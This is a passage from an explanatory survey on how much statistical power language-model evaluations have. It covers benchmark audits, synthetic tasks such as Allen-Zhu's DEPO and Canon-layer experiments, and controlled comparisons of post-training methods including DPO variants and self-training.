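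This result qualifies the advice to make tests larger. Adding questions reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but adding flawed or unsuitable ones can weaken the signal by more than it reduces the noise.

The second method averages the scores of several saved versions of each model. It raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, although accuracy on a single benchmark usually rose or fell by no more than about a point.

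The largest gains came from replacing the usual scores with bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. This improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. For the average of all 30, decision accuracy rose from 77.0% to 83.7%, and for Minerva MATH, a set of math problems, it rose from 51% to 90%. The small models could solve hardly any of those problems, so their usual scores were almost useless for choosing between designs.

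### How small a subset can be

Running a full benchmark can be slow and expensive, so some researchers use a small subset of its questions instead. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how well such subsets preserve the ranking of two models, using published answers from several hundred models on four benchmarks. For each subset, they found the smallest gap between two models' full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked the better model higher at least 80% of the time.

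No method of selecting ten questions could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Anchor Points, which groups similar questions and picks one from each group, did best of the methods with ten questions but worst with 1,000. With 1,000, nearly half of its groups contained a single question, while a few large groups covered much of the benchmark but contributed only one question each.

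Random selection did badly with very few questions. On MMLU, ten random questions could reliably rank models only if their scores were at least 20 points apart. With about 250 or more questions, random selection was competitive with the more elaborate methods on the three larger benchmarks and could rank models about two points apart.

Ranking models with similar scores takes a larger subset of a benchmark's questions. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, subsets of 25 MMLU-Pro questions could not reliably order pairs less than five points apart, which made up 51% of all pairs. With 1,000 questions, most methods of choosing the subset still could not reliably order pairs less than two points apart, which made up 21%.

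These limits are much smaller than minimum detectable differences. The better model scores higher 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but a significance test with 80% power requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors. For two models that score about 35% and whose scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable difference with 250 questions is 8.4 points. A subset on which the better model usually scores higher may therefore be good enough for choosing which experiment to continue, but it can't support a claim that two methods perform equally well.

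### From finished models to training methods

Apart from Heineman and colleagues' comparison of text collections, these audits mostly use finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways, including size and training data. Two training methods applied to the same base model usually produce a smaller gap in scores, so a benchmark that ranks public models well can still have too little statistical power to compare the methods.

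Pairing offsets some of this disadvantage, because models with the same base are likely to succeed and fail on many of the same questions. In Kotawala's results, the seventh and eighth models on MMLU-Pro are 0.91 points apart and their answers have a correlation of 0.90, so about 4,600 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. The eighth and ninth models are 0.86 points apart, but their answers have a correlation of only 0.75, so detecting that gap would take about 13,100 questions. Pairing does not reduce run-to-run variation, which can't be measured from a ranking with one trained model per entry.

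An audit's findings also depend on which models it covers. The best current models score near the ceiling on GSM8K, while models with a billion parameters score close to the floor. GSM8K may still work well for comparing training methods on a model between these extremes, even if an audit of the strongest models finds it saturated.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for an audit that comes closer to comparing methods. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, and developers often claim that the compressed version is as good as the original. For each claim, the audit calculates how many questions an equivalence test would need, using the claim's own margin or a margin of two points. If the developers used fewer, it labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", without calling it false. Auditors could apply the same rule to claims that two training methods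 are equally good, if they also counted training runs.

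## Experiments with synthetic tasks whose answers can be checked

In a synthetic task, a program generates the questions and works out the answers, so researchers can produce as many questions as they want, at whatever difficulty suits the models they are comparing. They can't do this with an ordinary benchmark, because its questions are fixed and stay the same even when they become too easy for newer models.

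### How generated questions raise power

A program can generate unlimited test questions, which nearly eliminates the noise that comes from the choice of questions. It can generate the few thousand needed to detect a two-point gap between training methods in seconds. Because the questions are new, their answers can't have leaked into the training data.

An automated judge's mistakes shrink the measured gap between models and may favor one of them. A program that compares each answer with the correct number largely avoids both problems, although it can still reject a right answer in an unexpected format.

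Adjustable difficulty is probably the most important feature of synthetic tasks, because the same advantage can take about 30 times as many questions to detect when scores are near the ceiling as when they are in the middle of the range. Researchers can make the questions harder or easier until scores fall in the middle.

None of this reduces run-to-run variation, but small models can learn many synthetic tasks, and training them takes little enough compute to repeat several times with each method.

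A synthetic task measures different things depending on how the models were trained. If the models were trained on the same task, testing them on new examples shows how readily each training method produces the skill. If they were trained only on ordinary text, the test shows whether they acquired the skill without being deliberately taught it. Researchers can also train models under one set of rules and test them under another to see whether what the models learned still applies.

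### Early tasks that were too easy

Synthetic tasks first became popular for comparing architectures, the designs of the networks inside language models. The standard architecture is the Transformer. Its main component, attention, lets the model use every earlier token (a word or part of a word) when it predicts the next one. Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have tried to replace it with components that require less.

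Associative recall was a common test of replacements for Transformer attention. The model is given a list of pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, and must output the number paired with B. Several architectures built on gated convolutions, which combine information from different positions with less computation, solved this task perfectly, as Transformers did.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) found that this parity was misleading. Of 17 models pretrained on ordinary text, the gated-convolution models predicted it less well than the Transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of words from earlier in the text. A Transformer with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

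The old task had a ceiling effect. It had one question per list, always in the same place, and usually drew on fewer than 50 different symbols. Arora and colleagues made a harder version with several questions per list, 8,192 symbols, and lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. Small Transformers still solved it at every length, while the gated-convolution models needed to be much wider for longer lists.

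In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to six tasks, including recall from noisy lists and compressing a sequence into a single token. They tested 21 architectures and averaged each score over a range of difficulties, which makes it less likely that all models score near the top or all score near the bottom. Scores on one task, memorizing fixed pairs, still barely differed between architectures and had no visible relation to how well larger models predicted ordinary text. Poli and colleagues point out that the lack of variation may explain the lack of a relation.

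### Multi-hop retrieval, step by step

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, argues that one-step recall is too shallow to compare architectures, and introduces five harder tasks. One of them, DEPO, tests how many steps of retrieval a model can do internally. A small example looks like this:

> A→E, D→C, F→A, B→D, C→F, E→B
>
> Start at F and follow the arrows three times. Where do you arrive?

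Starting at F, the arrows lead to A, then E, then B, so the answer is B. The program makes the question by arranging the letters in a single loop, shuffling the arrows and picking a starting point. It finds the answer by counting three places along the original loop. The model must answer straight away, because writing down each step would turn the problem into a series of easy lookups.

The task has three main difficulty settings:

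- **The size of the loop.** Training uses loops of different sizes, with small ones more common, and the test uses only the largest size. Depending on the version, that is between 75 and 375 items.
- **The number of steps.** Each training question asks for a random number of steps up to a maximum of 4, 8 or 16. The test uses the maximum and half the maximum.
- **The length of the names.** In one version each item's name is one or two tokens long. In the other it is five to seven tokens drawn from a tiny vocabulary, so the names look very similar.

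A random guess among 225 items is right less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option benchmark. Memorizing the questions is also impractical, since even 75 items can form about $3 \times 10^{107}$ different loops.

The number of steps in the questions determines whether the test shows a difference. Allen-Zhu compared ordinary Transformers with Transformers that had Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it and add about 0.5% more parameters in these small models. When training included questions of up to eight steps, the ordinary Transformer scored near zero even on four-step questions, while the version with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right.

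In some of the 16-step experiments, the two designs learned one-step questions at almost exactly the same rate, but the version with Canon layers did much better on questions with more steps. Testing only one-step questions would have shown almost no difference between them. For weaker architectures, tasks with 8 or 16 steps were too hard to give a useful comparison, so Allen-Zhu compared them on a version that stopped at four.

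The easy questions also help with training. Models tend to learn one step first, then two, then three, and without the intermediate questions their progress depends much more on luck. Allen-Zhu therefore mixed all the levels, which made the comparison less sensitive to the random seed.

### Large gaps in small models

Allen-Zhu's other four tasks test how many connected facts a model can track at once, how much it can memorize, whether it can calculate with what it has memorized, and whether it can learn a complex grammar. The models have roughly 100 million parameters or fewer. Part 4.1 gives scores of 90% and 5% as an example of how much architectures can differ on such tasks, and describes a gap of about two points as typical in ordinary pretraining.

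The comparison with ordinary pretraining used models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale in academic research. Changing only the random seed shifted scores by up to 4 points on one standard benchmark and up to 9 on a test of finding information in documents. Most differences between architectures, including most of the gains from Canon layers, were smaller than these shifts.

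Suppose the scores of training runs of the same design have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting a two-point gap between two designs with 80% power then takes about four runs per design, even with unlimited test questions. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of training one model with 8 billion parameters at roughly $100,000, so the eight runs would cost about $800,000. An 85-point gap needs far fewer runs, and each run on a synthetic task costs 100 to 1,000 times less.

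Even a huge gap between single runs is not always reliable evidence. On hard tasks, some runs may learn the skill while others don't, as Zhao and colleagues found with addition. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on the calculation task because of this kind of luck. To reduce the problem, Part 4.1 compares most designs at four model sizes and three levels of difficulty, and looks for a consistent pattern. It also reports the best result from several learning rates (which set the size of the adjustments that training makes to a model), so the scores reflect each design's performance after some tuning.

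### What a trillion tokens revealed

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests whether the results from small models hold in much larger training runs. It reports results for 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Like Part 4.1, it compares architectures rather than training methods, but comparing training methods raises the same statistical problem.

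Sixteen of the runs form eight pairs of Transformers, in which one model has Canon layers and the other doesn't. Both models in a pair use the same data, data order, random seed and learning rate. In every pair, the model with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 standard benchmarks. For each of the four combinations of model size and token count, the best run with Canon layers averaged 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than the best run without them.

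These gains are no larger than the differences that noise had obscured at 100 billion tokens, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. In all four settings, both runs with Canon layers beat both runs without them. If the layers made no difference and the runs were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 6 for one setting and about 1 in 1,300 for all four.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the parity at 100 billion tokens was never evidence against Canon layers. That seems right for choosing a design for longer training. But the true gap may have been smaller at 100 billion tokens than at a trillion, and if so, more sensitive tests at 100 billion would not have revealed the full gap seen later. The later runs also used better data, and Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better data made the difference visible.

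The benchmark average can also be insensitive to the amount of training. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer scored 57.7 after both 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) fell from 13.67 to 13.30. Batch size and learning rate also differed between the two budgets, so this is only a rough positive control. But if the average didn't change with twice as much training, it may well not change with a modest improvement in method.

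### Equal averages, unequal skills

The other 48 runs trained linear models, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory and so need less computation than Transformers on long texts. On the 13-benchmark average, most matched or beat an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

Allen-Zhu then gave all the models a simple retrieval task. The text states the birth years of five people, and the model has to repeat one of them. The researcher can make the task harder by inserting unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. A two-hop version gives the birth years of three people, then names three more and says only which member of the first group shares each one's birth year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group, so a model that guesses among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

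| Test of the 8-billion-parameter models | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 standard benchmarks | 66.9 to 67.7 | 67.2 to 68.2 |
| One-hop, no extra text | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| One-hop, 500 extra tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| One-hop, 2,000 extra tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| Two-hop, no extra text | about 50% | within 5 points of 33.3% |

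With no extra text, the models all score at the ceiling on the one-hop task, so it shows no difference between them. When the same models are tested with 500 tokens of extra text, even the best linear model is at least 1.3 points behind, and at 2,000 tokens the gap is almost 29 points.

A popular test of the same skill did not reveal the weakness. In that test, a model must report a "magic number" given in one odd sentence hidden in a long text. At 500 tokens, every model scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu suggests that the sentence is easy to remember because it stands out sharply from its surroundings, whereas a birth year looks like ordinary text.

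On the two-hop task, every model except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers was close to guessing, and adding 500 tokens of extra text removed most of those Transformers' advantage. Each test had 1,000 questions, so two models that are both guessing can easily differ by four points, and ranking them would be meaningless. These were base models with at most ten tokens for the answer, so they had no room to reason in writing.

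Architectures that share such a floor may still differ in how well they learn to combine two facts. When small models were trained directly on DEPO, a Transformer with Canon layers soon answered one-step and two-step questions almost perfectly, while linear models with the same layers struggled to reach 99%. Ordinary web text may contain too few clear examples of the skill for any of the larger models to learn it, in which case their scores can't show which architecture learns it better.

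Part 4.2 also makes a parity claim, which deserves the same scrutiny. Without the full set of Canon layers, the linear design Gated DeltaNet led a simpler linear design, gated linear attention, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With the full set, the two were within 0.3 points at every size, and their training curves were nearly identical. Allen-Zhu infers that the extra mechanisms in Gated DeltaNet do little more than mix neighboring tokens.

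This is better evidence than most findings of parity, because the same experiments detected other differences of about a point. But Allen-Zhu did not fix a margin in advance or repeat runs with different seeds. Gated DeltaNet also still led on MMLU, by 1.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.3 points at 3 billion. In Part 4.1, it did better than gated linear attention at calculating with memorized facts, even when both had Canon layers. The two designs look equivalent on the average of these benchmarks, but perhaps not on every skill.

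### From architectures to optimizers

Allen-Zhu suggests that the same problem affects research on optimizers, the rules that determine how training changes a model's parameters. An optimizer is closer to a training method than an architecture is. Wen and colleagues found that the advantages of new optimizers shrink when the older ones are well tuned, and shrink further as models grow. Part 4.2 suggests this may also be because standard benchmarks for larger models mostly measure skills that models learn equally well with any reasonable optimizer.

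Part 4.2 doesn't test this hypothesis. It also fits the evidence imperfectly, because Wen and colleagues measured prediction error on unseen text, not benchmark scores. A difference in reasoning could also have little effect on prediction error, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on reasoning. Allen-Zhu proposes comparing well-tuned optimizers on both standard benchmarks and reasoning tasks that the training data explicitly teaches. A gap only on the reasoning tasks would support the hypothesis.

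### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The researchers started from a version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, then gave it either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for each.

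In one card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each number once, and a program checks the equation. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions include the new values. A test with the original values can't distinguish a model that reads the rule and does the arithmetic from one that has learned to treat every king as 10.

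The second task is navigation through real street scenes. The model learns to follow compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative directions such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance, switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

| Change between training and test | Starting score | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
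|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row, and further fine-tuning lowered it. (With new directions, the navigation scores count correct individual moves, not whole routes.) In the card game, the evidence that reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that it improved on the starting model. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the gap between fine-tuning (3.4%) and reinforcement learning (15.0%) takes about 93 hands per method, while detecting the improvement over the starting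 model (11.5%) takes about 1,500.

Random choices among the permitted moves would probably beat the navigation score of 1.3%, so the fine-tuned model most likely kept giving compass directions. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the model lost its ability to navigate. The 90-point gap may reflect output habits more than navigation skill. Training also used only one rule, so a model could do well without reading it. Fine-tuning on examples with several different rules might give a better result.

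The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how many attempts the model had at each problem during training. The checking program gave feedback after each attempt. In the text version of the card game, performance under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts but by only 0.5 points with one. A study that allowed only one attempt could easily have reported that reinforcement learning had no effect.

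The starting model also mattered. Without initial fine-tuning, every reinforcement learning run failed because the base model's output was rambling and contained no usable answers. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek succeeded without initial fine-tuning, and they attribute the difference to the base model. Their experiment therefore supports a claim about these methods from a suitable starting point, and that claim may not hold for a model with a different one.

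In the image version of the card game, fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning even under the original rule. It still did worse in ten further experiments that varied the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained. Chu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning trained the model mostly to produce the text of the reasoning and too little to read the cards, but they did not test this.

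### Do the results carry over to ordinary training?

Synthetic tasks are useful because they leave out the complications of real text, and Allen-Zhu compares them to the frictionless planes of physics. But they can also leave out something that matters, as the old associative recall task did. A ranking on a synthetic task is therefore only a prediction about ordinary training, and researchers have to check it.

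Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 larger models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that architectures with better average scores on the six small tasks also tended to predict ordinary text better. The relationship was strong among variants of one architecture and noisier across different families. The ranking of the architectures changed considerably when the models read text as individual bytes instead of larger tokens, so no single synthetic ranking can be right for both.

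Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, found that pretraining a small model on an artificial task gave 67% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. This shows that artificial data can teach a model something useful, but it does not show that artificial tasks can rank training methods correctly.

Allen-Zhu's two papers contain a more detailed list of predictions. The table compares the predictions based on the small models with the results at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

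| Prediction from synthetic tasks | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Held in all eight matched pairs |
| They help gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 (a third linear design) least | Mostly held, but at 3 billion parameters Mamba2 gained more on the benchmark average than Gated DeltaNet |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | Held on the average, less clearly on MMLU |
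| Adding Canon layers never hurts | Failed for Mamba2 at 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU |
| Linear models retrieve less reliably from their input | Held at every size |
| Linear models learn multi-hop retrieval more slowly | Untested, because almost every model was guessing |

Synthetic tasks have been good at predicting whether a change will help or hurt larger models, but much worse at predicting by how much. Canon layers increased the number of retrieval steps a small Transformer could manage by a factor of two to four, but raised the benchmark average of larger Transformers by about a point. A developer could therefore use the synthetic tasks to decide which ideas to try at scale.

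One person designed the tasks, invented the Canon layers, ran the large experiments and decided which predictions to list. That leaves a lot of room for choices that favor the approach, even honest ones. The predictions were not sealed in advance either, since the current version of Part 4.1 already mentions preliminary results from the larger runs. Against this, Allen-Zhu has released the code and results for all 64 runs and the weights of the 16 Transformers, so others can check much of the work. (The weights of the linear models are not public.)

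Other groups have found some of the same things. Arora and colleagues had already attributed a gap between architectures to recall, and Part 4.2 cites a separate study in which an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 was poor at looking up numbers in a phone book. Two recent models with more than 500 billion parameters use short convolutions similar to Canon layers, which suggests that the idea is practical but isn't a controlled comparison.

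Another limitation, which Allen-Zhu states explicitly, is that these experiments measure how fast models learn, not what they could eventually achieve. All the small models train for a fixed number of training steps, and an ordinary Transformer might match one with Canon layers on 16-step questions if it trained for long enough. Speed still matters because every real training run has a limited budget. In the larger runs, a Transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary version's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens.

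But differences in learning speed can disappear with more training, so a synthetic task can also have a ceiling. In the memorization task of Part 4.1, models learn invented biographies. After seeing each biography 100 times, architectures differ clearly in how much they have stored. After 1,000 times, the differences shrink, and even an architecture with a major component removed can store facts about as efficiently as the rest. Researchers who compare training methods on such a task have to choose the amount of training as carefully as the difficulty of the questions, and test at more than one point during training.

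## Controlled comparisons of post-training methods

In a controlled comparison, researchers change only the training method and keep the starting model, data and software the same. This rules out many other explanations for a gap in scores, but it doesn't guarantee enough statistical power to tell the methods apart.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) describes a framework that runs 51 post-training algorithms on shared software. About 240 training runs with it cost roughly $705 in computing. One experiment compares eight algorithms on open Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, although not every algorithm ran at every size. Another trains the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. All training uses GSM8K problems, and the main test is GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.

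Comparisons between families of methods are less controlled. Supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers, so a gap in their results may come partly from the data.

### Twenty versions of DPO

For a request $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training with DPO minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

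Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly each pair counts. Among the variants, IPO uses a squared error, while SimPO and ORPO both drop the frozen copy. SimPO also adjusts for answer length, and ORPO combines the preference signal with supervised fine-tuning.

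Li found that no variant did significantly better than plain DPO. The table gives some of the GSM8K results. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, without a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Lead over DPO, in points | p-value | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.013 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
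| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.019 | 0.8 to 6.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.061 | −0.2 to 5.4 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.62 | −2.5 to 3.9 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

ORPO's lead would be significant as a single comparison. Li made 19 comparisons and therefore used a corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, which ORPO's lead did not meet. The correction is reasonable, but missing a strict threshold with five runs is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. If ORPO's true lead were 4.1 points, an experiment of this size would detect it at that threshold only about one time in five.

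For a variant whose runs vary as much as DPO's, the standard error of the difference is $2.27 \times \sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.44 points. The standard deviation is uncertain with so few runs, so the usual multiplier of 2.8 rises to about 3.2. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 4.6 points without the correction and about 7.7 points with it.

Li states that the power to detect a one-point difference is 80%, but at the reported spread it is about 9% without the correction and below 1% with it. The null result makes a gain of eight points or more unlikely for most variants, but it can't rule out a gain of two or three, which many developers would want. SimPO's poor result is an accidental positive control because it shows that the experiment could detect a gap of 11.5 points.

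If a variant and DPO were truly equal, showing that they are within one point of each other would take about 90 runs of each. Training that many runs for all 20 methods would cost around $1,600 at Li's prices, and would show equivalence only on these GSM8K questions.

Li concludes that changing the loss function improves scores by about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. But some of the paper's results suggest larger differences. In a separate set of runs with three seeds per method, IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5% and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%, an average lead of 3.2 points for IPO. Singling out IPO after seeing the scores makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, IPO led in both experiments, so it is worth testing again with more runs.

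### Repeated runs that were not repeats

Li made those three-seed runs after discovering a bug in the software that orders the training data. It had used the same seed every time, whatever seed the researcher chose. Three supposedly separate DPO runs had all scored exactly 51.18%, with an apparent standard deviation of zero.

With the bug fixed, DPO's average fell to 49.1%. SimPO had scored 43.4% in the original runs, but its three new runs ranged from 36.9% to 41.1%. The five methods stayed in the same order, but readers could not have told from the original scores how much another run might differ.

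The bug also leaves it unclear why the reported test scores of all 20 variants differ between seeds. For 12 of the variants, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds, which suggests that the runs were copies. Li doesn't explain the differences in scores. If some of the variation came from testing instead of training, the standard deviations don't measure run-to-run variation correctly, and the power calculations based on them are also wrong.

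### A harder test that showed less

At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored between 38.7% (SimPO) and 58.0% (SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards) on GSM8K, a range of 19.3 points. On the 5,000 harder problems of MATH, the same five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a range of 0.54 points. The standard error of a single MATH score is about 0.63 points, so SimPO's move from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is no evidence that the ranking changed, although Li describes it as an inversion.

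MATH was large enough and easy enough to show a difference between the methods. A paired comparison on its 5,000 questions can detect a gap of about 1.8 points if the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and SimPO's score of 27% is well above the floor. On GSM8K, SGRPO led SimPO by 0.78 in log-odds. If that lead reflected general mathematical ability, the item response model would predict a score of about 44% for SGRPO on MATH, but SGRPO scored 26.6%.

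The most likely explanation is that training on GSM8K improved something specific to GSM8K. Li suggests this was mainly the answer format. That doesn't fit the results at this size very well, because in the runs before the bug was fixed, a more forgiving scoring rule increased supervised fine-tuning's lead over SimPO from 11.2 points to 12.5.

Three general benchmarks showed just as little difference between the methods. The trained models' averages had a range of 0.47 points, and none was more than 0.29 points from the untrained model's. This is useful evidence that training on school mathematics did no large damage to other skills, but it is little help in choosing between the methods, because the benchmarks tested skills the models were not trained on. A harder test can distinguish the methods better only if it still measures what they changed.

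### A floor made by the scorer

Li's main scoring rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, while a flexible rule searches for the answer elsewhere in the response. The choice of rule made a very large difference to the 3-billion-parameter model's score.

| Model | 3 billion, strict | 3 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | not reported |
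| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score under the strict rule, but all three methods lowered it by 19 to 22 points under the flexible rule. A developer who saw only the strict scores would have wrongly concluded that supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved the model.

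The floor also weakens a null result elsewhere in the paper. Li trained the smaller models in full but trained the largest with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. To check whether this mattered, Li tried both approaches at 3 billion parameters and found no detectable effect. SimPO, for example, scored 6.9% with both. These comparisons used strict scores near the floor and one or two runs per method, so they had little chance of showing a difference.

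### Rankings that change with model size

SimPO scored 15.7 points below supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and 9.4 points above it at 7 billion. Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain a 25-point swing. A developer who chose a method using the smaller model would have rejected SimPO, which scored highest on the larger model.

It is less clear how much of this reversal reflects mathematical ability. Under the flexible rule, SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters shrinks to 0.7 points, and SimPO places fourth of five methods, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. But SimPO's flexible score is lower than its strict score, so the flexible rule must reject some answers that the strict rule accepts, and neither rule cleanly measures how many problems the model solved.

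SimPO's two-point lead over DPO under the strict rule is even less certain. Each method's two runs at this size gave identical scores, and Li reports reruns with working seeds only for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, so the comparison effectively has one run per method. The study also has one author and covers one model family, so researchers would need to repeat it on other models before treating the rankings as general.

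### Measuring change against an unchanged model

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a null test like Kaplan's. They gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as trained copies to measure how much scores change without training.

The trained copies learned from different sources of solutions over three rounds. In self-training, the model learned from its own solutions, either those with correct answers or those that matched its most common answer. As a positive control, another copy learned from a stronger model's solutions (distillation).

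Xu and colleagues counted the problems each model gained or lost. When they gave the untrained model 200 MATH problems twice and took one answer to each, it seemed to lose nine problems and gain six. The answers could differ even though the sampling temperature was zero, because the server processes several requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%. When they instead used the success rate over 128 answers per problem, the untrained model lost one problem and gained none.

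Some researchers count a problem as a new ability if the untrained model never solved it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. Under this rule, with 128 attempts, the untrained model itself appeared to gain the ability to solve 7 of 25 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but when Xu and colleagues compared eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model in every possible pairing, the stricter rule still produced a false gain on 5.8% of the problems. Estimates from only four of the evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, so measuring the error rate once or twice wasn't enough.

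They then pooled all eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each trained model against this shared baseline. The new test detected no improvements in the untrained model. After distillation, it detected improvements on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model had rarely or never solved, depending on the seed. Self-training improved at most two of the 22 in any run.

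On the ten problems that the original model had never solved, distillation improved five and self-training improved two, a difference that was not significant. Alongside this null result, Xu and colleagues report that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if training raised a problem's success rate to 2.4%. The result therefore limits how much self-training is likely to have helped on those problems.

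A test can also be too hard to reveal harm. Xu and colleagues predicted that self-training on majority answers would damage the model most where those answers were usually wrong. On AIME, at least 70% of them were wrong, yet the model lost no problems. It had few to lose, because it had reliably solved only 8 of the 60 before training. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, self-training on correct solutions raised the average score by 5.6 points, with 149 problems gained and 106 lost. An untrained model given the same number of tests typically appeared to lose eight.

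On the same problems, distillation seemed to do the most damage, with 177 losses. The distilled model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the length limit cut off up to 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%, which the scorer then counted as wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore excluded the losses from their conclusions about ability.

### When training runs vary more than questions

Xu and colleagues ran self-training on majority answers with three random seeds and scored all three models on the same 175 problems. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the others. The ratios of problems lost to problems gained were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, respectively.

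For the run that looked helpful, the 95% interval for the ratio, based on the choice of questions, was 0.46 to 0.79. The ratios from the three seeds covered a range about three times as wide. Two researchers using the same method and data, with one run each, could have reached opposite conclusions, one of them reporting a clear benefit with a narrow interval.

Counting gained and lost problems also takes more data than comparing averages, because only problems near the boundary between solved and unsolved are likely to change. Xu and colleagues calculated that they would need about 249 gains and losses per method to compare the two kinds of self-training. Their 112-problem pilot produced 24 gains and losses.

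They had a similar difficulty when testing whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 requests, refusals seemed to fall by 10 percentage points after training on correct solutions. They then wrote 50 requests and ran the test three times on the same saved models. For training on majority answers, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second change was significant. The minimum detectable difference was about 11 points, so the larger test couldn't reliably detect the drop of about 10 points that had prompted it.

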